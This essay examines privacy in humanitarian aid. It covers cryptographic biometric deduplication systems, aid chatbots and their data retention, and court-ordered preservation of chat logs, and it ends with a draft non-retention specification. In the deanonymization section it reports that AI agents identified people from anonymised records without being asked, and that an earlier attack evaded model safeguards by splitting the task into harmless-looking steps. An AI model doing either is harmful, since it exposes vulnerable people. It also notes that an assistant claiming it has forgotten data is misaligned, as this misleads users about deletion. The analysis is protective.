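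Their solution is to require several fingers or both irises to match. If each of four fingers has a 1% false match rate and the errors are independent, all four will match a stranger's once in 100 million comparisons on average. A newcomer to a programme of 10,000 then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly refused, and the agency should expect about one false match for every two programmes of that size. Two irises with a false match rate of 0.01% each give the same odds.

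This makes it easier to register twice, because one bad scan is enough to hide a duplicate. If each finger fails to match 1% of the time, the system could miss up to 4% of people who return. The researchers accept this risk because they consider refusing a hungry person worse than feeding someone twice. People with worn fingertips are also more likely to escape detection than to lose aid, whereas they are more likely to lose aid when staff check fingerprints at a food distribution.

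A yes-or-no answer makes mistakes harder to correct. Janus does not show which template matched, so staff cannot compare the two records as UNHCR staff do. They would have to resolve the case by interview or by asking people who know the applicant. If a woman lost her card, Janus could show that she had registered before but could not help her find her record.

#### Changing the keys and shutting a station out

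An attacker could break into the station in March and the provider in June, then combine the data copied from each. Janus therefore lets the two computers periodically refresh the shares or keys that protect the templates. In the secret-sharing version, both computers change their shares using the same random seed, then delete the old shares and the seed. The templates stay the same, but a share copied before the refresh cannot be combined with one copied after it. With homomorphic encryption, the provider creates a new key and the computers convert the stored templates to it without exposing them. Refreshing does not help if an attacker breaks into both computers between two refreshes.

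If an armed group seizes the station, the provider can stop taking part in comparisons. The station's templates are then useless, and the enclave version stops returning results. In the first two versions, the provider could also make the templates permanently unreadable, including any copies the captors had made, by deleting its shares or its key. But Janus has no operation for removing one person's template, so someone who leaves the programme would have to wait until the agency destroyed the whole store.

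### xDup: comparing lists between organisations

Janus finds people who register twice with the same programme. Several organisations work side by side in most crises, and estimates put duplicate registrations as high as 15%. xDup, which Rausch and colleagues presented in 2026, lets organisations look for people on each other's lists without exchanging the lists. It uses names, dates of birth and similar details rather than biometrics.

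Two records of the same person often differ, for example because one clerk writes "Fatima" and another "Fatema". xDup breaks each record into short runs of letters and uses them to produce a string of 511 bits, so that similar records give similar strings. The two spellings share the pairs "fa", "at" and "ma", so their strings differ in relatively few places. If two strings differ in no more than 132 places, xDup treats the records as possible duplicates.

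The local team splits each string into two random-looking shares and sends them to servers run by the headquarters of two organisations. The servers compare the new registrations with everyone else's without revealing any of them. The team then collects the results and learns which of its registrations have a possible match, and with which organisation. A committee of representatives compares the full records and decides whether they describe the same person.

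Rausch and colleagues tested xDup on invented records with realistic errors. Against a database of 131,072 people, it missed 0.57% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098% of new registrations. If 15% of a batch of 2,048 new registrations were duplicates, xDup would find about 305 of 307 and wrongly flag about two other people. The researchers estimate that the servers would need three hours for such a batch, compared with more than ten days for an earlier method. Checking one person while they wait would take 7 to 11 seconds. The local team needs only a laptop and can send its records whenever it has a connection.

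xDup works only if people give their real details, so an agency that cannot verify names should not rely on it. Someone could also try to register under a neighbour's name to find out whether the neighbour receives aid. A captured local team could submit thousands of names for the same purpose, and the researchers see limits on the number of queries as the only defence. A match also reveals more than Janus does, because it names the other organisation. If that organisation runs an HIV programme, the match could disclose a person's illness.

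No aid agency has publicly reported using Janus or xDup. In an October 2024 interview about *Janus*, Wouter Lueks, who worked on both systems, said he could imagine building a prototype that combined Janus with an earlier card system for handing out aid, and that the ICRC would certainly be interested. Rausch and colleagues have published the core code of xDup but tested it only on synthetic data. Neither system has yet been tested with dirty scanners, power cuts or staff under pressure.

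### One programme, three designs

Suppose an agency registers 10,000 people in a town and an armed group seizes the registration station, including its computers, passwords and scanner. The group wants to know who has received aid. The design of the biometric system determines what the group can learn.

| | Readable central store | Cards only | Janus with homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
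| Can the agency find double registrations? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it restore a lost record from a fingerprint? | Yes | No | No |
| What can captors learn before headquarters reacts? | Templates and records of all 10,000 people, and perhaps of people elsewhere | No stored templates, but any card they find marks its owner as a recipient | Whether a particular person has registered, if they have that person's fingerprints |
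| What can they learn afterwards? | Everything they copied | The same as before | Nothing from the stored templates |

If a registration station can read the central database, a group that seizes the station can copy the database on the first day. Headquarters can cut the station off from the central server, but it cannot recall a copy. UNHCR's registration sites also keep a local database, and how much of it the group could read would depend on its encryption.

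If templates are stored only on recipients' cards, the group gets a scanner and some blank cards but no list of templates. It could still stop people on the road and search them for cards. A recipient who hears about the seizure in time can destroy her card, but she then loses her proof that she is entitled to food. Without a list, the agency also could not detect double registrations at any point in the programme. If 2% of people registered twice, it would hand out about 200 extra rations at each distribution.

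With Janus, the group can query the system until headquarters shuts it off. If the group also has a national fingerprint database, it could submit stored prints instead of bringing people to the scanner. A check against 10,000 people would take about 5.5 seconds with four fingerprints, so the group could check roughly 5,200 people in eight hours. Few of the results would be wrong, because the researchers designed the system to avoid false matches. The enclave version would be much more dangerous here, because its checks are about a hundred times faster.

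The agency could reduce this risk by limiting how many queries the provider will answer. Staff in UNHCR's Malawi pilot took over two minutes to enrol each person, so a limit of 60 an hour would not slow a station with two clerks, and captors could check at most 480 people in eight hours. Headquarters also needs to learn quickly when it has lost a station, for example by requiring staff to confirm each morning that they are safe. The researchers' security proofs assume that both computers follow the protocol, so captors who rewrote the station's software might learn more than a yes or no while the provider was still answering.

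All three designs fail if the station also has a spreadsheet of names and addresses for planning food deliveries, because captors would open it. Janus protects biometrics, so the agency would have to limit the other fields separately. The earlier card system that Lueks mentioned could help, because each card allows only one collection per distribution round.

### Objections

In some programmes, even confirming that a person is registered can endanger them. If a clinic treats only survivors of torture, or an agency helps only one persecuted minority, an official who learns that a man has registered also learns that he survived torture or belongs to that minority. The Janus paper recognises this danger and gives the Taliban's use of captured American devices as an example, although the evidence for that case is weaker than the paper suggests. Shutting off the provider limits the danger but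 does not remove it. A small programme of this kind may do better to skip deduplication and accept that a few people will register twice.

Janus would be slow for an agency that wants to search globally. UNHCR had almost 12 million people in its biometric system, about 1,500 times as many as in the larger Janus tests. At the speed per comparison in those tests, a check with four fingerprints would take almost two hours and use more than 200 gigabytes of data for each newcomer. Better computers working in parallel could reduce the time, and more fingers or irises would keep false matches rare. The enclave version would need only about 75 seconds, but it has the weakest long-term protection. For now, Janus suits a single regional programme. To adopt it, UNHCR would also have to give up retrieving a person's record from a fingerprint, which is much of the reason it built a central store.

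Cryptography also cannot stop a clerk from photographing people in the queue or copying names into a notebook. Janus relies on the station to delete each scan, though scanners with built-in protection could remove that weakness. Cryptographic protection is still worthwhile, because a dishonest clerk could copy an ordinary database in minutes but would need weeks to photograph 10,000 people.

Privacy technology could also lead agencies to collect more data. Rausch and colleagues warn of "privacy-washing", in which an organisation points to a secure tool to make a harmful system look acceptable. An agency that now relies on community lists might start fingerprinting everyone because Janus made it seem safe. The ICRC's policy leaves room to expand its use of biometrics as protective technology improves, but staff must first show that they could not achieve the same result without biometrics.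 An agency that has never measured its duplicates would struggle to show this.

Donors may still insist on seeing individual records. Hayes and Marelli describe growing demands for "end-to-end auditability", meaning that a donor can follow its money to the final recipient. They argue that cards can provide this without a biometric database. An agency could report how many rations each site handed out and let auditors visit a sample of households that agreed to it. Some donors may accept such evidence, since donors in Haiti were satisfied with WFP's work without biometrics. If a donor demands a full list of names, the agency has to refuse or let the donor hold another copy of the list. The agency has the best chance of negotiating before it signs the grant.

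## What an AI assistant holds after a crisis conversation

An aid agency can shorten a registration form, but it cannot control what a frightened person types to an AI assistant. People can send a name, a medical history or a photograph of an identity card even if nobody asked for it. Several organisations may then hold those details, and the sender may know of only one.

### How assistants reach people in crises

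Some displaced people use general chatbots. Yudytska (2026), in *Digital mutual aid among migrants, in the shadow of ChatGPT*, gives the example of a Ukrainian migrant who asked ChatGPT to explain the types of rental contract in Austria.

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a non-profit organisation, also runs its own online information service, Signpost, which has reached more than 20 million people since 2015. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) describes an AI pilot in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early pilots, the answers met the IRC's quality standards only about 75% of the time, so staff had to review them before sending. The IRC has since tested AI agents in eight countries, and some reply to users directly.

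In November 2025 the International Rescue Committee (2025) launched Alma, a WhatsApp assistant for refugees and other newcomers to the United States. GOAL, an Irish aid organisation, runs a WhatsApp chatbot in Uganda that answers questions about Ebola and gathers reports of symptoms and rumours. UNHCR uses AI more cautiously. According to UNHCR's *CareLine* (2026), the agency's software sorts refugees' emails and flags possible duplicates, but staff make every decision that affects a person. Some Red Cross tools, such as the Lebanese Red Cross's offline assistant for operational security, serve staff.

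Aid workers also use chatbots on their own initiative. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026) reports that 93% of 2,539 people surveyed across 144 countries and territories in 2025 had used AI tools, but only 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. A follow-up in January 2026 found almost the same figures. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy) reports that 30% were using custom-built AI agents by then. People who use AI may have been more willing to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

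In *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI*, Coppi (2026) found that most of the organisations he assessed were unsure how to regulate staff use of AI tools, and noted that people often rely on free or cheap versions. So a refugee's details could end up in a chatbot she has never used, because a caseworker pasted in her letter to translate it.

### Where one message goes

Suppose a woman in a refugee camp writes to an aid agency's WhatsApp assistant. She types her name and camp block, attaches a photo of her refugee card and asks how to renew it. The assistant needs to know which country she is in and what kind of card she has. The photo also gives it her face, her card number and perhaps her date of birth.

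When someone talks to an AI assistant through a messaging service, a copy of the conversation stays on their phone, where a relative or a soldier at a checkpoint could read it. WhatsApp encrypts messages in transit, but the aid organisation's software has to read them to reply. GOAL's *Privacy Statement for ANCHOR for Ebola (Uganda)* lists six outside services that process data for its chatbot, including WhatsApp, the message-routing company Twilio and Google's cloud.

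GOAL deletes the user's phone number after moving the data to its own database, but it keeps conversations for five years to study disease trends. Those conversations may still contain a name the user typed. The International Rescue Committee's *AI for Life Mapping Assistance "Alma" Data and Privacy Policy* (2025) says that Alma's logs include free text, which the IRC filters afterwards. It gives no fixed period for keeping them. Filtering before storage would be safer, because a thief could copy an unfiltered log. Software that strips names from text may also leave a photograph of a card untouched.

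Alma sends users' questions to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI keeps this data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Where available, the IRC uses "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store questions or answers.

Alma keeps a profile of details the user has shared and adds it to later conversations so that the user does not have to start again. Each time, the model provider receives those details again.

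Some assistants can search the web or use other programs. If the model puts the woman's name in a search query, the search company also receives it.

If the assistant cannot help, it may pass the person to a member of staff, whose software opens a case. Signpost's pilot used Zendesk's customer service software. The International Rescue Committee's *Data and Privacy Policy* for Refugee.Info, a service staffed by human moderators, covers names, phone numbers and any sensitive details people send, but does not specify how long this information is kept.

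**Training data.** A provider may use conversations to train later models. The IRC does not train models on Alma users' data and says its providers do not do so by default.

If the woman asks ChatGPT instead, she deals with OpenAI directly and its consumer terms apply. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, covers people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A separate version covers refugees in Kenya or Bangladesh.

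| | Alma | GOAL's Ebola chatbot | ChatGPT in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No fixed period published | Five years | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Phone number or account | Phone number identifies the user | Number deleted after transfer to GOAL's database | Name and contact details held with the account |
| Memory | Stored profile | None described | Saved memories, which the user can delete |
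| Training | No | Not stated | Possible unless the user opts out |

OpenAI also offers Temporary Chats, which it deletes within 30 days. It can keep any of this data longer for legal, security or safety reasons. Users who turn on personalised advertising let the company use past chats to choose advertisements, which someone asking about a refugee card might not expect.

The risk depends heavily on how long the holder keeps a conversation. At the 2% yearly chance of loss used earlier as an illustration, a holder has about a 9.6% chance of losing control of a conversation it keeps for five years, and about a 0.17% chance if it deletes the conversation after 30 days.

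### What the model controls

An assistant can protect the woman through five behaviours. The model controls part of each, and the provider or the aid body controls the rest.

| Behaviour | What the model can do | What only the provider or aid body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | Answer without requesting a name or card | Offer access without a phone number or account |
| Not repeating | Leave her name out of replies and summaries | Remove it from the stored message |
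| Not writing to memory or tools | Leave identity data out of saved notes and search queries | Switch memory off and control software that builds profiles from logs |
| Not identifying | Decline to name someone from a face or clues | Prevent others from analysing the stored text with another system |
| Telling the truth about storage | Give only information that its instructions support | Supply accurate instructions and update them |

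According to a Mashable report reposted by the blog soundtech2 (2025), the IRC instructs Alma to tell users not to share identifying details, or even their immigration status, unless they are comfortable doing so. The warning helps only if it comes before users share those details. The woman in the example sent a photograph of her card in her opening message, so the aid body would have had to warn her before she wrote or block photographs. The model should still ask for details that change the answer, such as the country she is in.

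Not repeating her name has a smaller effect. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the application usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message. If her name is in the first of ten messages, the provider may receive it ten times even if the model's replies never include it. Leaving it out of replies still keeps it off the lock screen of a shared phone and out of any summary passed to staff.

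Banning an assistant from recording identity data anywhere would sometimes hurt the person the ban was meant to protect. Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid*, describes Razia, a Rohingya woman who was wrongly dropped from a food register. A chatbot passed her case to a human decision maker, and she was back on the register within a day. Kapila's opinion article gives few details of the system, but nobody could have restored her ration without knowing who she was. When a person asks an assistant to open a case, it can include their name in the case without also saving it to memory or putting it in a web search.

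If the woman asks the assistant to forget her name and it replies that it has, the reply is probably false. The assistant can stop using the name, and it may have a tool for deleting a saved memory, but it usually cannot delete the chat log or the provider's copy, or even check whether they exist. To answer accurately, the assistant would say that it will not use her name again but cannot erase the log, and tell her whom to ask for deletion.

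The model also depends on information from the aid body, whose documents can be unclear. Alma's policy warns that people's messages may reveal their ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, but later says that the IRC does not collect any sensitive personal data. That may refer only to the information Alma asks for, but a model that repeated the statement to a user would mislead her.

A supplier can also change the system without the aid body's knowledge. Coppi describes Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people seeking help. The company behind Tessa replaced its fixed replies with AI-generated ones, and the chatbot began giving potentially harmful answers. The association said nobody had told it about the change, while the company said its contract allowed the upgrade. A supplier could likewise change what data it stores, and the assistant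 would go on giving users the old description.

### When a court overrides deletion

A court can override a provider's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its articles to train models without permission. In May 2025 US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. She refused OpenAI's request to reconsider and, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, thought it too early to judge whether the order was proportionate.

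OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as organisations that connected their own software to OpenAI's models through its ordinary interface (the API). The order did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI would therefore have had to preserve messages sent to an aid chatbot on the ordinary API, whatever the aid body had promised its users. With zero data retention, OpenAI had no messages to preserve, much as the ICRC has no central store of templates to hand over.

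In October 2025 the judge approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI kept the data it had already set aside from April to September 2025, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It said that only a small legal and security team could access this data. The agreement therefore gave more protection to a Syrian in Greece who deleted a chat in June 2025 than to a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh who did the same.

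The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over a different set of chats, a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and rejected OpenAI's argument that handing over the chats would invade users' privacy. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the data. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

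Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs. They also alleged that before the lawsuit OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). If that is true, there were copies of some conversations that the users probably knew nothing about. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had still not decided the main copyright question in early November.

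OpenAI did not break its written promise, because its policy of erasing deleted chats within 30 days made an exception for legal requirements. But an assistant that told a user in June 2025 that OpenAI would erase her deleted chat within 30 days would have been wrong. The news organisations wanted evidence about their articles and had no interest in finding or harming users. A government looking for a particular person could have different motives, and OpenAI's policy allows it to share data with authorities when the law requires it.

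### How little it takes to identify someone

One of the court's safeguards was removing identifying details, which gives less protection now that language models can work out who someone is from scattered clues. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

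They also used transcripts of scientists talking to an AI about their work, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists they tried, got 2 wrong, and refused or gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

A larger test used a four-step system to match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. A language model extracted clues from the posts, the system searched for similar profiles, a model compared the best candidates, and the system named someone only if its confidence score was high enough. With the threshold set so that 99% of the names it gave were right, the system identified 45.1% of users. An older method without language models identified 0.1%.

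The forum users were probably easier to identify than most people, since they had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. Refugees may also have left fewer traces online. But someone who holds an aid register does not need the web to identify them. Suppose a chat log shows that an unnamed woman has four children, arrived in March and lives in a block of 120 households. If one household in ten has four children and one in twelve arrived in March, and the two are unrelated, about one household in the block matches her description. Anyone with the register could find her by sorting it.

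Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people during harmless tasks without being asked, and did so more often when asked. A caseworker who asks an agent to summarise anonymous complaints could therefore get names back. In a test using film ratings that Netflix had released without names, agents identified 79.2% of people from very few clues, compared with 56.0% for an older method.

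A model that declines to name people protects them only from users of that model. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier attack on the scientists' interviews that avoided a model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps. Someone who steals a chat log can also choose a model without such safeguards. Once the text has left the provider or aid body, people are protected only by the details left out of it.

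### What carries over from aid registers

The problem of dependence in biometric registration applies only partly to AI assistants. GOAL tells users they can stop using its chatbot at any time without negative consequences. This is probably true, since the chatbot only gives information and GOAL also has a phone line. Users are less free to stop if an assistant becomes the only practical way to reach a caseworker, and budget cuts like UNHCR's make that more likely.

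Like biometric data, crisis conversations persist, and deleting them can be difficult. Because GOAL deletes phone numbers, it may not be able to find a person's conversation if she asks it to erase her data. With Alma, the IRC can find a user by her phone number, but it needs her name and contact details to confirm who she is before it deletes anything. Letting people delete a conversation themselves, without proving who they are, would avoid both problems.

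Alma's and OpenAI's policies allow personal data to pass to another organisation in a merger or bankruptcy. Alma's policy also allows the IRC to share data in response to a legal process. This could matter to Alma's users, who are refugees and other newcomers, because their right to stay depends on the same government whose courts could demand the logs. A message about a missed deadline or an undeclared job could harm the person who wrote it.

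### Where the comparison fails

UNHCR keeps a central biometric store mainly to detect duplicate registrations. That reason does not apply to a chatbot that gives information, because it does not matter if the same woman asks twice how to renew her card. The IRC has a better reason to keep some logs, because its early pilots fell short of its standards about a quarter of the time and staff cannot correct bad advice they never see. They need the question and the answer to correct it, but rarely the person's name.

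People also volunteer details to an assistant that few registration forms would ask for. A man may mention that he deserted from an army, or name the cousin who is hiding his family, though the cousin has not agreed to this. An agency can leave religion off a form, one of the limits described in the previous section, but it cannot exclude a topic from free text in the same way.

In other ways, chat logs are less useful to a persecutor than a register. They cover only the people who wrote in, and their details are unchecked and may be false or about a friend. They do not usually include fingerprints or iris scans. The court case exposed chats to lawyers under a protective order, which is very different from Bangladesh sending lists of Rohingya refugees to Myanmar.

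The IRC and OpenAI also lack the UN's legal immunity, so a court can order them to keep or hand over records. But some users have stronger rights over their data than refugees have over their UNHCR files. GOAL is subject to EU data protection law, so a Ugandan who objects to its use of her messages can complain to an independent regulator, whereas UNHCR decides complaints itself.

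## Writing the rule: how non-retention could be specified

An aid body that wants its assistant to keep less data has to write down what the assistant should do with a name, a photograph or a story. It can start from the rules that the company that trained the model has already written for the model's conduct.

### What the published specifications cover

A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants its models to act and which instructions take priority when they conflict. The developer uses it in training and publishes it so that outsiders can compare the model's conduct with the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents state aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect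 the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version of the Spec, which is reorganised around five values and adds guidance on context, meaning saved memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises this guidance. The model should not use information "merely because it is available", and should consider whether it is out of date or would reach the wrong audience. It should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. It must also not claim that something has been saved, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this, which would rule out an assistant falsely saying that it has forgotten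 a refugee's name.

*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of confidentiality. A woman tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The rule that the message must not reveal the pregnancy governs whom the model tells. Non-retention means that nobody stores identity data once the task that needed it is finished, so it also raises the question of whether the pregnancy should be in the model's memory at all.

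Both companies rank instructions by their source. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) put its own root rules first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally weak defaults. An aid body that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models counts as a developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this ranking essentially unchanged in the October 2026 version, but noted that OpenAI's explanation of the root rules now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information. He disliked the change because OpenAI had also reduced the emphasis on physical harm. For refugees, exposing private information is often a physical danger too, since a leaked address can lead to an attack.

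The Decoder reports that Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from users and from operators, the organisations that build on it, such as an aid body. Operators can restrict and adjust what Claude does, but Anthropic tells Claude not to let them use it against the users it serves. By default, Claude should refuse to help an operator collect users' data illegally. That protection depends on local law, and Afghanistan had no data protection law when its payroll databases were built. Anthropic lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, but violating them is not among its few absolute prohibitions.

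Privacy policies and contracts determine how long data stays on a server, and a model cannot enforce them. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, argues in a brief that without clear regulation the public largely depends on developers to protect privacy voluntarily. Aid bodies can still add their own stricter rules. OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain, so aid bodies can copy the wording even if they use another company's model.

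### Privacy as appropriate flow

KIberblick reports that OpenAI uses the term "contextual integrity" in its new guidance. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the idea in 2004 and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, passing on information respects a person's privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which they shared it, so privacy does not require secrecy. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness but not to tell her employer.

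Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters. The last is the "transmission principle", the condition under which information is transferred, such as confidentiality or consent. The table applies the five parameters to the case of a woman who asks an aid agency's assistant to help renew her refugee card.

| Parameter | The card renewal | A change that would make the flow inappropriate |
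|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | Her brother, whom she mentioned in passing |
| Sender | The assistant, at her request | An employee who found her details in a log |
| Recipient | The agency's registration desk | A web search company |
| Type of information | Her name and card number | Her religion, or why she fled |
| Condition of transfer | The desk uses the details only to renew the card | The desk keeps them to check later where she lives |

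This gives a checkable rule: *when a user asks to renew her card, the assistant may send her name and card number to the registration desk for that renewal, and may not send them to anyone else or send anything else about her.* A log of the assistant's outgoing messages would show the recipient and the details sent, and the conversation would show whether she had asked for the renewal. Neither would show what the desk did with the details, so the agency would have to check its own staff separately.

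Contextual integrity has two weaknesses as a basis for such rules. Nissenbaum starts from established norms and treats a departure as suspect until someone justifies it. But people have hardly had time to form norms about confiding in chatbots, and some established norms in aid are dangerous. For example, UNHCR routinely shares basic details with host governments, and the fact that this is customary does not make it safe for every refugee.

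The account also has no separate parameter for time. If an agency stores a conversation for five years, the conversation can later reach a recipient nobody foresaw when it was stored. The simplest remedy is to put an end date in the condition of transfer, so that a flow without one counts as a violation.

### An illustrative specification

The draft below is the author's own, and no company or aid body has adopted it. It covers an assistant that an aid body offers to people in a crisis and to its own staff.

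| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Default | Do not ask for identity data unless the answer depends on it. Do not put it in memory, notes, search queries or other tools. |
| 2. Permitted purposes | If a person asks for a task that needs identity data, send only the necessary details, and only to the service that the aid body lists for that task. |
| 3. Storage | The aid body deletes identity data from the conversation when the task ends, and uses a model provider that does not store it. Records that have to last go in the aid body's case system, with a deletion date. |
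| 4. Disclosure | Do not give anyone identity data about another person. Do not name people from photographs or clues, or list them by ethnicity, religion or a similar trait. |
| 5. Honesty about retention | Tell people who stores their data and for how long, if the instructions cover it. Admit it if they do not. Never report a deletion without confirmation. |
| 6. Exceptions | If a life is in immediate danger, send emergency staff the details they need. If people want to preserve their own account, explain who will hold it and help them. |
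| 7. Overrides | People may relax clause 1 for their own data. The aid body may change the list of services. Nothing in a conversation can relax clauses 4 and 5. |

Clause 3 addresses the aid body because a model controls only part of what happens to a message. Clause 7 has a similar limit. The aid body would put the draft in its instructions to the model and could delete it a year later under pressure from a government or donor. Clauses 4 and 5 would bind the aid body only if the model's developer adopted them at a higher level, or if a contract or the software's design kept them in place.

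### Five hard cases

#### A parent searching for a child

A father writes that he lost his six-year-old daughter at a bus station two days ago. He gives her name, a photograph and a description of her clothes. The search depends on these details, so clause 1 allows the assistant to ask for them, and clause 2 allows it to send them to a tracing service such as the one the Red Cross runs. But clause 4 forbids giving anyone identity data about another person, including the daughter, so it needs an exception for services listed under clause 2.

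The assistant also cannot tell a father from a man pretending to be one. A trafficker or a violent former partner could send the same message. The details should therefore go only to tracing staff, and the father should learn where his daughter is only after staff have confirmed who he is and that she would be safe with him. Clause 4 has this effect even with the exception, because it still bars the assistant from telling him anything about her. Clause 1 stops the assistant from searching the web with her photograph.

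A search can last for years, so the tracing service has to keep its record. The assistant does not need a second copy, and the aid body can delete the conversation once tracing staff confirm that they have the case. If the girl disappeared an hour ago in the same camp, clause 6 applies, and the assistant should alert on-site staff before it asks the father to fill in a form.

#### A caseworker asking for a table by ethnicity

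Suppose the assistant can search a camp's register, and a user who says she is a caseworker asks for a table of residents by ethnicity, with photographs. She may be arranging interpreters or checking whether one group is missing out on food, and she needs only counts for either task. The assistant can offer a count for each block and leave out groups of fewer than ten people, because a count of one can identify a household. Under clause 4, it refuses to produce the table of names and faces.

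In its constitution, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Claude should refuse the most dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to do harm. Most people who ask for this table are probably caseworkers, and refusing does them little harm if they can get the counts, but a single stolen laptop or coerced employee could expose everyone in the camp.

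OpenAI's broader commitments might not stop the request. OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines did not change in October, but the caseworker's message mentions neither. A user could also split up the request, asking about ethnicity one block at a time and for the photographs a week later. The aid body can prevent this more reliably by connecting the assistant to a version of the register without ethnicity or photographs.

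A protection officer sometimes needs the names, for example to move a threatened minority overnight. She can look them up through her own access to the register, which logs who opened which files.

#### A user who wants an asylum history remembered

A man preparing an asylum claim asks the assistant to remember the dates of his two arrests, the prisons and his route out of the country. He will have to tell the story several times over many months, and officials may treat a changed date as a sign that he is lying. Clause 7 lets him relax the default, and because he asked explicitly, the assistant would not be inventing a lasting preference for him.

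The main risk is that the state deciding his claim could demand the log, which would contain both his confused early account and the corrected one. A lawyer's notes usually have legal protection that a chat log may lack. The assistant should therefore first offer to write a dated summary for him to keep or give to his lawyer. If he still wants the assistant to remember, it should save only the details he approves, omit his relatives' names, show him the entry and explain how to delete it. His choice is free only if he would get the same help after saying no, which was not true of biometric registration in Bangladesh.

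#### A witness recording an atrocity

A woman has filmed soldiers shooting her neighbours and wants a court to see the video. If the aid body follows clause 3 and deletes the video when the conversation ends, it may destroy the only evidence of the shooting. But a thief or a hostile government could use the video to find her if it stays on an ordinary chat server.

Courts also need to know that nobody has altered a recording. The International Bar Association launched the eyeWitness to Atrocities app for this purpose in 2015. It records the time and place of each image and sends it to a secure store. Under clause 6, the assistant should tell the witness to keep the original file unchanged, explain who would hold a copy, and help her reach such a service or an investigator. It should not interview her about the killings, because its questions could suggest details to her, and a defence lawyer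 could later compare its tidy summary with her testimony.

Clause 6 covers only people's "own account", while the video shows her neighbours and the soldiers. Changing the words to "what they witnessed" would cover the video, but it would also help an informer who wanted to send the authorities a video of people at a secret prayer meeting. The difference is who receives the video, so the exception should cover only sharing with courts and investigators on the aid body's list.

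#### An official presenting a legal order

An official uploads a photograph of a court order and tells the assistant to list everyone in block C who has asked about leaving the country. The assistant cannot check the signature, the court's authority or the official's identity. Under the 2025 Spec, text in an image or a quoted document has no authority by default, so the assistant should not treat the order as an instruction. Under clause 7, it gives the official only the contact details for the aid body's legal office.

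The assistant should not tell him that the order is invalid either. The police may be looking for a kidnapped child, and referring them to a lawyer could delay the search by hours. A UN agency can invoke immunity, while a charity may have to comply. OpenAI's emphasis on obeying applicable law does not settle which of these positions is right. If a model took it to mean obeying any official with a document, it could end up helping the government the refugees had fled.

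Courts will send most legal orders to the aid body or the model provider rather than through a chat window, as the New York court did when it told OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. Clause 4 has no effect on such orders, so users are protected only if clause 3 has already removed the data.

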